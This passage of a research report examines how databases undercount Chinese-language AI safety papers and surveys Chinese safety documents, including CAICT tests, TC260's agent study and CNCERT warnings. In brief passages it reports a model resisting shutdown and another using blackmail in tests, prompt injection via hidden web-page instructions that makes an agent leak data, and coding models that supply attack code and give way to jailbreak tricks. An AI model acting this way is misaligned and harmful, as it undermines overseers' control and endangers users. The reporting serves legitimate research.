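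Labels for Chinese papers became more accurate around 2016, mainly because the CNKI papers had disappeared from the database. A user who saw the error rate fall could easily think the database had improved.

In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how often OpenAlex mislabels the language of articles. Fourteen people checked a sample of 6,836 articles from 2000 to 2020 and determined the language of 5,747, mostly from the full text. About 15% of OpenAlex's labels were wrong. From this sample, Céspedes and colleagues estimated that the whole database had about 5.5 million Chinese, 4 million Russian and 3.6 million Korean articles labelled as English. These estimates are uncertain because each rests on a few dozen articles at most. The evidence is stronger that Chinese and Russian articles are mislabelled as English more often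 than the reverse, since far fewer English articles had a Chinese or Russian label.

The results for South Korea seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues also examined papers labelled as English from South Korea, France and Indonesia, taking 200 per country from each of five years between 2000 and 2023. Few of the South Korean and French papers were in another language, but a relatively high proportion of the Indonesian ones were. The two studies may both be right about Korean, because Zheng and colleagues sampled only papers that OpenAlex had linked to an institution in the country, while Céspedes and colleagues did not require such a link. Nobody appears to have checked whether articles in Korean-language journals often lack a linked institution, as Chinese ones do, but if so, Zheng and colleagues' method would miss most of the mislabelled papers.

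OpenAlex has since rewritten its whole system. The new version, called Walden, was due to become the default on 1 November 2025 (OpenAlex, 2025). It detects languages with a new method, based on tests in *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (Holmberg Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2025). OpenAlex says that many papers previously labelled English now have the correct label. Its staff checked a random sample of papers whose label had changed and found the new one right in the vast majority of cases.

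That check could not reveal the Chinese papers, probably many, that are still mislabelled as English, because their labels had not changed. The new method still relies on the record and not the full text, so if a record contains only an English title, even a perfect language detector will report English. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and colleagues stress that identifying the language of a title differs from inferring the language of the article. In their tests, the methods missed larger shares of articles in Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Russian than in other languages.

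The rewrite may also have improved coverage. OpenAlex (2026) reported adding 192 million works from repositories and from DataCite, another DOI agency, bringing its total to 477 million. Those sources are not obvious places to find Chinese journal articles, but no one seems to have repeated the comparison with Wanfang since.

### Why the gap is invisible from inside the database

In late 2024, a search of OpenAlex for Chinese-language articles in the 734 covered journals would have returned about 77,000, or 1.2% of the almost 6.5 million the journals had published. About three-quarters of the articles were missing from OpenAlex, and nearly all of the rest had the wrong language label.

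The analyst could not have noticed either error from the search results, because missing articles don't appear there and mislabelled ones look like ordinary English papers. The analyst would naturally conclude that Chinese researchers rarely publish in Chinese, and that a search in English therefore misses little.

Wrong language labels also undermine a common check, in which researchers run an analysis on all papers and again on English papers only, then compare the results. In the old OpenAlex data for 2003 to 2011, most of China's papers labelled as English were Chinese-language papers from CNKI. Removing the papers labelled as Chinese would have changed almost nothing, and researchers would have wrongly concluded that language did not matter. The false fall in Chinese output appeared even in the English-only data that Zheng and colleagues used.

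More than 96% of the papers that editors select for Web of Science are in English. The database gets its language labels from publishers, and *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) judged these labels more accurate than OpenAlex's, but they cover only the papers that the editors selected.

Estimates of how much research is in English depend heavily on the database and the accuracy of its language labels. For 2000 to 2020, Céspedes and colleagues put the share at 96% in Web of Science and 75% in OpenAlex, or 68% after they corrected OpenAlex's labels. Lockhart and colleagues excluded non-English papers from their study of China's rise in science, and defended the choice partly by citing an English share of 80% to 95%, depending on the field. They also noted that no database indexes research comprehensively across languages. The corrected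 68% leaves out the Chinese articles that OpenAlex never collected, so the true share of English is probably lower.

CSET's Merged Academic Corpus avoids part of this problem because it includes CNKI directly, but its analysts still have to identify the relevant papers.

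## How AI safety papers are identified and counted

CNKI is no longer a source for the Merged Academic Corpus. Schoeberl and colleagues listed it among six sources in July 2023. *Documentation*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data tools built on the corpus, now lists five sources, none of them mainly Chinese: arXiv, OpenAlex, The Lens (a commercial database of papers and patents), Semantic Scholar (a free index of papers) and Papers with Code (a site for machine-learning papers and their software).

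ETO says that earlier versions covered Chinese journals better, but that it and many other organisations outside China can no longer access the sources. It does not name these sources or say when it lost access. Its change log records new data sources in November 2023, which may be when it lost CNKI.

In the 2023 corpus, about 15 million papers published since 2010 had a title or abstract in Chinese. The current corpus holds more than 280 million papers from all years, of which at most 3%, or about 8 million, have a Chinese abstract. Chinese titles are rarer than Japanese ones, which make up 5%. The corpus now gets its Chinese journals largely through OpenAlex, which holds only a small share of the papers in China's core journals. Anyone who repeated CSET's study of China's security forces with today's corpus would probably miss most of the forces' AI papers, which were only in CNKI.

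### Labelling a paper as AI

CSET uses classifiers, models that label papers as belonging to a subject or not, because there are too many records for people to read. It trained them on arXiv papers, which experts had already sorted by subject. Authors tag their own papers when they post them, and volunteer editors correct the tags.

ETO trained separate models for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics on the titles and abstracts of the tagged papers. It then ran each model on every other paper in the corpus from 2010 or later with an English title or abstract. A paper that the vision, language or robotics model flags also gets the AI label.

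Schoeberl and colleagues tested the 2023 version of the AI classifier on arXiv papers kept out of its training. Of the papers it flagged, 89% had an AI tag on arXiv (its precision), and it found 87% of the papers with such a tag (its recall). Recall fell to 81% on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. One of the papers it missed, from 2011, was about releasing data for analysis without exposing the people in it.

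These tests used papers written for an international readership, almost all in English. Neither Schoeberl and colleagues nor ETO reports testing the English abstracts printed in Chinese journals, where the translated terms may differ from those on arXiv.

The English-text condition excludes a large part of the corpus. About 29% of the papers (80 million) have a title only in another language, and the classifiers can score those only if they have an English abstract. ETO says translating every title and abstract would cost too much.

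ETO uses a newer method to find papers on large language models and on chip design. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, summarises each paper's title and abstract in one sentence and then classifies the summary. Gemini can read Chinese, but ETO applies the same English-text condition here, so papers that don't meet it are still left out.

### Labelling a paper as AI safety

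A paper counts as AI safety only if both the AI classifier and a second classifier for safety flag it. ETO had no authoritative list of safety papers to train the safety classifier on, so it wrote its own definition. The definition covers topics such as robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs change), misspecification (giving a system the wrong goal), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment.

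ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might fit the definition and marked each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader on 75%. With this much disagreement, no classifier can match every reader's labels, so its measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels ETO used.

A few thousand labelled articles are not many for training a classifier. ETO therefore wrote 83 simple rules that could each vote on whether an article was about safety. Sixty-nine were based on particular words, patterns or dates in the title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 on groups of articles with similar wording. On average, about five rules applied to each article. Software combined the votes into provisional labels for the 2,806 articles and 15,000 other AI papers, and ETO trained the final classifier on these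 labels.

On articles that staff had labelled by hand, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

### Correcting a count for errors

Analysts can use these two rates to correct a count. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 papers. At a precision of 73.1%, 731 of them really are about safety. Those 731 are 79.8% of all the safety papers among those it scored, so the total is:

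1,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 916

The classifier wrongly included 269 papers and missed about 185, so the raw count is about 9% too high.

The correction assumes that the AI classifier passes every safety paper to the second stage. If it misses 13% of them, as it did with AI papers on arXiv, the combined recall is about 69% and the corrected total rises to about 1,050, which would make the raw count slightly too low.

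A bigger problem is that precision depends on how common safety papers are in the set being searched. ETO's average score for relevant and irrelevant articles together, combined with its other figures, implies that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. Safety papers are probably much rarer in AI research as a whole, so precision is likely to be lower there.

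If 5% of 10,000 AI papers were about safety, the classifier, with the same error rates, would find 399 of those 500 and wrongly flag about 1,240 others. Its precision would be only 24%, and 1,000 flagged papers would imply about 300 relevant ones instead of 916. Actual precision is probably higher, because ETO picked many of the test articles for their possible link to safety, and ordinary AI papers should be easier to rule out. But ETO reports no test on a random sample of AI papers, so it is unclear how much higher.

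Correcting the count for the classifier's precision and recall doesn't account for papers it never scored, because those measures describe its performance on articles with English text. The corrected count would be 916 whether another 200 or 2,000 safety papers existed only in Chinese. To estimate how many there are, someone would have to read a sample of Chinese papers.

### Searching Chinese text by keyword

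Schoeberl and colleagues recommended covering Chinese papers by running the classifier on English text and a keyword search on Chinese text. They accepted treating the two languages differently because the classifier was clearly the better method wherever it worked.

CSET developed its 35 Chinese keywords in 2019 and 2020. Analysts began with obvious terms such as "machine learning", searched for papers that used them, looked for other terms in those papers' titles and abstracts, and kept the ones that tended to appear in relevant work.

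The list is dated. Four of its 35 terms mean "face recognition", but none means "large language model" and none concerns safety. The search would find a Chinese paper on the safety of large models only if its title or abstract contained a term on the list, such as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or 神经网络 ("neural network"). The analyst would then need another way to separate the safety papers from the rest.

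Schoeberl and colleagues did not test the Chinese search directly. Their longer English keyword list found only half of the papers from leading AI conferences. On arXiv, it found 62% of the AI papers, and 79% of the papers it returned were about AI. They concluded that anyone using keywords in Chinese should review the results carefully by hand.

They also tried two methods that can label papers in languages the classifier cannot process. One inferred a paper's subjects from the papers it cites or that cite it, but this worked for only one in five non-English publications. The other grouped papers by citation and labelled the group as AI if most of its papers were about AI. Both would work less well for Chinese papers in OpenAlex, because few of them have any references recorded.

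China's apparent share of AI research varied with the method used to identify papers, even when the corpus included CNKI. Chinese institutions had authors on 44% of the AI papers that the keyword search found, 38% of those from the classifier and 35% of those from the citation groups. The American share was 13% or 14% with all three methods.

Language explains only part of that spread. About 19% of the papers the classifier identified as AI, or some 515,000, had Chinese text as well as English, so it was able to identify many papers from Chinese journals from their English titles and abstracts. Without CNKI, far fewer such records are available to score.

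### A published series whose description changed

People who use the figures rarely see these details. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) belongs to the series of CSET counts whose description changed from publications in English and Chinese to papers with an English title or abstract. It also listed books and theses as covered, but by April 2026 Our World in Data no longer mentioned them.

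The dates may help show whether the data changed or only the wording. Our World in Data retrieved the figures for the earlier edition on 22 October 2025, six days after the latest entry in ETO's change log. If ETO's classifiers already ran only on English text by then, the reference to Chinese-language publications was out of date when it appeared. The log is not conclusive, because ETO may have edited its documentation without recording the change.

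Comparing China's totals for 2016 to 2023 in the two editions would be a better test. Much lower totals in the later edition would suggest that CSET had removed papers. If the totals barely changed, the earlier edition probably included few papers without English text. Until someone makes that comparison, anyone who cites the series should give the date of the edition.

### Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers

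Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, compiles its own list of Chinese papers by hand. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it gathered preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found an average of 6 a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the last six, or about 130 in all.

Concordia AI included only research on frontier AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models and specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It counted GPT-3.5 as frontier AI but not the older GPT-3. Concordia AI acknowledges that this definition excluded many safety papers about smaller models. It also left out military AI and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings that house it, although the usual Chinese term covers both safety and security. It did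 include research on resisting attacks that make a model misbehave, and on the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

A paper available only in Chinese could have been counted, since the report's criteria don't restrict language. But the report's account of technical research gives no breakdown by language, so it is unclear whether any were. Several things suggest there were few. Concordia AI was looking for work on the newest large models, which researchers tend to post quickly as English preprints. The projects it highlights mostly have English names, such as SALAD-Bench and ToolSword. It also judged the leading research groups partly by their best-paper awards at nine top machine-learning conferences, though this didn't affect which papers it counted.

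Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It identified 28 key research groups, compared with 11 in 2024, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly a tenth of the papers.

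Chinese research on frontier safety has almost certainly grown a great deal, but the figures don't show that it almost quadrupled in two years. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are for single months, which can be unusually high or low. EconoTimes does not report whether Concordia AI kept the same criteria. Even if it did, a fixed cutoff between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would exclude much less work in 2026 than in 2024, because researchers now have far more capable models to study. Part of the rise could come from the same groups moving their safety work to newer models.

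The number of key groups also depends on the criteria for inclusion. In 2024 it fell from 13 to 11, even though the number of papers was rising, because Concordia AI had made the criteria stricter. To qualify, a group needed a researcher with at least three papers as one of the last two or three authors, the positions usually given to whoever guides the work.

### How the definition of safety changes a country's share

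ETO and Concordia AI both count "AI safety papers", but they would often disagree about the same paper.

| | ETO's classifier | Concordia AI's 2024 count |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English title or abstract required | No stated condition |
| Models | AI of any kind | Frontier models only |
| Main topics | Robustness, misspecification, bias, explainability, value alignment | Alignment, robustness, misuse, evaluation and interpretability of frontier models |
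| What makes a paper Chinese | An author at an institution in China | A substantial contribution from Chinese authors |
| Most recent data | Last two years may be incomplete | Reached the month of publication |

A paper that explains the decisions of a small face-recognition model fits ETO's definition of AI safety research but not Concordia AI's. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up very little of Concordia AI's count, partly because Chinese researchers were doing much of that work on smaller models. A reader who saw only this count might conclude that Chinese researchers had little interest in interpretability.

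Concordia AI counts papers on watermarking a model's output or detecting deepfakes as safety research, but those topics are not among the examples in ETO's definition. The two organizations also differ on what makes a paper Chinese. Concordia AI included a ByteDance team among the key Chinese groups even though US-based researchers had done the relevant work.

The definition of safety research can change a comparison between countries even when the research stays the same. Suppose country A publishes 900 papers on the robustness and bias of ordinary AI systems and 100 on frontier risks, while country B publishes 600 and 400. Each country has half of the papers if the definition includes both kinds, but A's share falls to 20% if only frontier risks count. No study appears to have measured how much China's share of safety research changes with the definition.

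Concordia AI's figures cannot show China's share of the world's AI safety papers because it collects only Chinese papers. Dividing its count by ETO's world total would be a mistake, since the two numbers cover different topics and models. ETO's shares are more consistent because it applies one definition to every country, but it requires papers to have an English title or abstract. That requirement excludes almost no American research, but it leaves out safety research that Chinese journals publish without such text. ETO also misses everything in the Chinese journals that are no longer available to its corpus.

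That loss probably varies by topic. Both counts should capture most work on frontier models. Applied engineering papers more often stay in Chinese journals, and they fit ETO's broad definition better than Concordia AI's narrow one. The English-text condition and the missing journals would therefore probably lower China's share more under the broad definition.

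## Chinese safety and governance documents outside the journals

ETO and Concordia AI count only research papers, but Chinese institutions also publish a great deal of grey literature on AI safety, most of it in Chinese.

| Issuer | What it publishes on AI safety | First language | Official English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State think tanks, such as CAICT | Long reports and test results | Chinese | Seldom |
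| TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards | Frameworks, standards and technical studies | Chinese | For its 2024 governance framework, but apparently not for its study of agents |
| CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cyber incidents | Warnings and advice to users | Chinese | Apparently not for its warnings on agents |
| Ministries and regulators | Rules, drafts and warnings | Chinese | Mainly for statements on foreign policy |
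| Industry associations, such as the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Voluntary commitments and product tests | Chinese | Unclear |
| Companies | White papers and articles on WeChat | Chinese | Seldom |
| Hosts of international conferences | Action plans and expert reports | Chinese and English | Usually |

Nobody appears to have counted how many of these documents have official English versions, so the last column is a generalisation from a few examples of each kind.

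### The issuers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) helps write national standards and tests companies' models. It is a state think tank that answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The white-papers section of its English website includes *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk, but the file is in Chinese. CCID, another MIIT think tank, published *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), also in Chinese, on the risks of models that run on phones, smart-home hubs and factory equipment.

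CAICT and the AIIA jointly run a set of voluntary safety commitments. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them and 18 had publicly described how they carry them out. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) judged these descriptions too generic to reveal much about any one company's safety practices, so readers who don't know Chinese have missed little.

Small changes of wording matter more in regulations. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued final rules on ethics reviews of AI projects, and the internet regulator and four other agencies issued final rules on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compared both with their drafts. The draft ethics rules called for institutions to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped that condition. The companion rules became less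 strict for adults. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final text calls only for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Readers who relied on English summaries of the drafts would now be wrong about both sets of rules.

Companies publish at greater length in Chinese than their English announcements suggest. China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper on AI safety governance, has eight companies among its authors, including Huawei and Baidu. Other companies post on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. In *2026大模型伦理深度观察*, an essay Tencent's research institute posted there, Cao (2026) discusses interpretability, alignment, safety frameworks and whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. A Chinese AI site reposted it, so people can read it without WeChat.

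Some company notices reach English readers at once. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported this the same day. News about the most capable models seldom remains available only in Chinese for long, because foreign governments and customers want it.

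### Warnings about agents

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a series of warnings that Chinese agencies issued in early 2026 about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. On 5 February MIIT flagged security risks in some versions through its vulnerability database. In mid-March CNCERT warned that attackers could make the agent leak data by hiding instructions in a web page. It also warned of malicious plug-ins and of agents that misread what their users want. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname, which also warned that OpenClaw might spread misinformation.

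Ordinary people read these warnings. The manual's title got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a newspaper report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. A foreign analyst who searched for the usual Chinese terms for AI safety could still have missed the manual because it was presented as a guide to farming lobsters.

CNCERT later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to running OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal, and on 1 July 2026 released a general guideline on deploying and using agents. USITO, an association of American technology companies in China, announced the guideline in a few lines of English (*TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*) and linked to a fuller note on its members' site.

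### How CAICT's 2025 safety report reached English readers

On 24 November 2025 CAICT released a research report on AI safety and security, its third long report on the subject in three years. The report sorts AI risks into categories, proposes which ones to tackle first, compares Chinese safety tests with foreign ones, and gives the full results of CAICT's tests of coding models. Its "frontier risks" are models that resist alignment and models that become self-aware. It cites AI agents that conversed in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness. That is weak evidence, since two programs can switch to a more efficient code without being aware of anything.

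The report reached English readers in parts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, published in December at the earliest, summarised the risk ranking and main test results in a few hundred words. ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, carried the next account on 16 March 2026, sixteen weeks after the report was published.

Ding's readers had voted for him to cover CAICT's announcement of its 2026 tests, but it contained so little detail that he turned to the November report. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he links to what he labels a full translation but writes that he had gone through only half of the report. He describes the report as a 40-page PDF, while Concordia AI gives 58 pages, so they may have used different versions.

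The two summaries overlap little. Ding's leaves out the ranking of risks, which places loss of control low, and Concordia AI's leaves out several findings about individual models. One omitted finding, by CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group, is that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, contained sensitive content. Another, by researchers at Peking University, is that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. Neither summary explains what separates a medium-risk model from a high-risk one.

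In January 2026 CAICT published a second report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The two titles differ in English only by the word "governance", so they are easy to confuse. Taibo published a short English brief, *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), on 9 January. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding translated the first half from a slide version and asked for volunteers to help translate the full text.

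Much of what CAICT says there about frontier risks comes from research in English. It cites findings that OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario, which English readers could already have known. The chapters on Chinese industry are harder to replace with English sources. They describe how the Postal Savings Bank of China filters customers' questions and its model's answers, and how new power plants and coal-chemical projects require AI components that can detect anomalies while running and return to a safe earlier state. CAICT is also building a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security companies and independent hackers can report flaws.

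### CAICT's tests of 2025 and 2026

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA in April 2024. The benchmark uses more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods to assess models on banned content, data security and social ethics. Its first results of 2025, released in May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT later published figures showing that all fifteen models hallucinated in more than 10% of their answers. For models that also handle images or sound, CAICT puts the rate above 30%.

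In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, on three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting code, and explaining code in words. It checked whether the models produced faulty code and whether they would help an attacker. The governance report describes a test set that CAICT probably used. The set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, based on fragments of real open-source projects and combined with 13 attack methods.

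| Overall rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

When asked to write code from a description, the models gave people without expert knowledge working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get past their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

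CAICT did not name the models behind most of its results. Eleven of the 15 models received a medium or high rating, and only six of the 15 came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been among the eleven. But nobody can tell from the ratings which model to avoid. Western government testers identify the models they test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 about as capable in cyber operations as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

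The CAICT percentages describe models that have since been overtaken. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured what the models can do, while CAICT mainly measured how readily they help with an attack and how often their code is wrong, so an analyst assessing the danger from an open model needs both.

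Even specialists who read Chinese can miss these tests. Ding had seen the benchmark's hallucination results but not its coding results, so he concluded in an earlier issue that the benchmark was shrinking. He corrected himself in March 2026. He was partly right, because the 2024 version had included questions about whether models seek power or are hostile to humanity, while CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucination and coding.

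On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which restored and extended the wider scope. It covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, agents, and the use of AI in particular industries. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

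For the next round, CAICT invited companies to register products for testing in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The categories included coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and security agents. Concordia AI pointed out that they covered only part of version 2.0 and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test models for all the frontier risks. A test category may therefore exist without CAICT having tested any model for it. Registration is also voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay out, which limits how much can be learned from the results.

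### TC260's study of agents

TC260 writes many of the standards that turn Chinese AI policy into technical requirements. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. Two weeks later TC260 named agent safety as one of its six AI priorities for the year.

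It also published a 90-page study of the safety and security of agents. The study divides an agent's work into four capabilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats across the four, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorized tool use, and failures that spread between systems. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as a sign of some concern about losing control.

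The paper proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. These cover how agents are tested, how they connect to each other, how they work together, and how their uses are classified by security level. A general security framework is first on the list and will probably be published first.

Foreign companies and governments can use a list of planned standards to learn, before any rule exists, what Chinese developers may soon have to do. TC260 has already consulted on one of the listed subjects, interactions between AI agents. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

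European standards officials had an early chance to notice the study. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), by the European standards expert stationed in China, describes the event in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April at which TC260 apparently released the study. On the agenda SESEC published, five technical reports, including one on AI agents, shared a ten-minute slot.

English databases offer less help. AGORA, ETO's collection of AI laws and policies, includes TC260's best-known AI document under the entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). The editors marked it as especially important, but according to the entry, AGORA does not track the issuing authority by name, so a user browsing by issuer would not find TC260.

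Some of the technical content may reach English through international standards bodies. CAICT, China Telecom, China Mobile and the phone maker Vivo support *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, a technical report planned at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU expects to finish it in December 2027, about 20 months after TC260 released its study. By then, both agents and the Chinese rules for them will probably have changed.

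### Where loss of control ranks

In its November 2025 report, CAICT proposed that regulators rank risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gave medium-to-low priority to the loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). CAICT accepted that the harm would be very severe but judged it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

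CAICT's method pushes such risks down the ranking by counting low maturity and low likelihood separately. The two largely overlap, because a technology that does not yet exist is unlikely to cause harm soon. An assessor who multiplied severity by likelihood might put the same risk near the top. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what CAICT wants regulators to do first than of how dangerous it thinks advanced AI could become.

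Translation adds another uncertainty. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature while compiling its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). The ordinary Chinese word, 失控, can mean that a machine stops following its rules or that people lose the ability to manage it. By the first meaning, an office agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control. CAICT's low ranking concerned only AGI, so CAICT may still be concerned about today's agents.

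CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. A Chinese model may therefore have passed a demanding safety test that included few questions about the dangers that concern foreign assessors.

### Documents written for foreign readers

The documents that foreign readers find most easily give a different impression. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Chinese and English. It contains 13 proposals for international cooperation, including shared safety-testing platforms, mutual recognition of test results, a system for sharing information about threats, and emergency response. That November, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator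 organises, released a report on global AI safety and governance in both languages. The two researchers who led the work, one Chinese and one from Cambridge, warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international protocols for halting dangerous experiments.

Technical work follows the same pattern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports in English on Shanghai AI Lab's assessment of the severe risks of leading models.

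Reading only these documents could give an exaggerated impression of how much Chinese institutions prioritize catastrophic risk and test for it. CAICT's ranking does not put that risk first, and its description of Chinese safety tests shows that they do not mainly look for it. The documents could also suggest that Chinese institutions hope to manage the risk through the United Nations, which is incomplete because most of the practical work happens at home, through standards, ethics committees, warnings and rules for particular products. The Action Plan also lacks a clear route to implementation, since the conference issued it rather than the central government, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body in charge of carrying it out.

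In the key points of a July 2026 report, published in Chinese, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) describes China's work around the Action Plan mainly as supplying open-source models, digital infrastructure and training to developing countries. Safety evaluation tools appear in a longer list of what those countries need. This is one university centre's account, but it suggests that the plan's development half has advanced further than its safety half.

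Chinese institutions and scholars also discuss catastrophic risks with domestic audiences. The November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but CAICT's president had warned of AI misuse in those fields at the Shanghai conference four months earlier. CAICT then included misuse in dangerous fields in its benchmark. Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the Shanghai AI Lab assessment, also leads TC260's new working group, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Legal scholars make similar arguments in Chinese. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the central government the power to suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival.

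An institution can announce a report in English but publish the full text in Chinese. On 17 July 2026, Fudan announced a report on the risks of superintelligence in CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). Foreign readers could learn from the English announcement who led the work and where the launch took place, but the full report is in Chinese.

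## AI work in Japanese, Korean and other languages

Foreigners can usually open Japanese and Korean sources, which don't appear to have anything like CNKI's restrictions or the blocking that Brussee measured on Chinese government websites. Analysts are more likely to miss a Japanese or Korean document because nobody on their team reads the language or thought to look. No one seems to have measured how many foreign analysts look for these documents.

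### Journals and their databases

J-STAGE, a platform run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, held 5,814,517 articles from 4,179 titles at the end of March 2025, according to the agency's presentation *J-STAGEの現況とメタデータの重要性* (2025). The totals include closed journals and volumes of conference papers. More than 80% of the journals are free to read, and the agency wants the platform to make Japanese research known abroad. CiNii, the index of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, covers Japanese articles, books and dissertations.

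Neither service appears to publish a count of AI papers by language. In the early 2010s, Japanese academics tended to write their original research papers in English and to use Japanese for reviews, short notes and conference papers. If Japanese AI researchers still do this, someone who reads only English sees most of their finished results but misses the early and practical work they present in Japan. That supports the sceptics about journal papers, but it doesn't apply to government documents.

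South Korea's KCI is easier to search from abroad because Web of Science offers it as a separate database. According to the library at the University of California, Santa Barbara, users can search KCI's titles and abstracts in both Korean and English, and most records link to the full text. The library says KCI covers about 2,000 journals, of which more than 1,500 were new to Web of Science. Someone who searches only the main Web of Science collection will therefore miss roughly three-quarters of them.

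It is unclear how much of the Korea Citation Index (KCI) is in Korean. University at Buffalo Libraries' *KCI-Korean Journal Database* says the index covers over 2,300 journals and adds about 100,000 records a year, with 72% of articles in English and 28% in Korean. Wikipedia's *Korea Citation Index* says it mainly covers research written in Korean. The 72% may refer to the language of the records rather than the articles, the same confusion that led OpenAlex to label Korean articles as English. There also appears to be no count of KCI's AI papers by language.

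Korean journals are also fairly open. Of 1,890 journals in KCI, 67% let anyone read articles on their websites without logging in, but only 14% used a Creative Commons licence, which gives advance permission for some kinds of reuse. A foreign institute could therefore read most of the journals freely but might need permission to publish translations.

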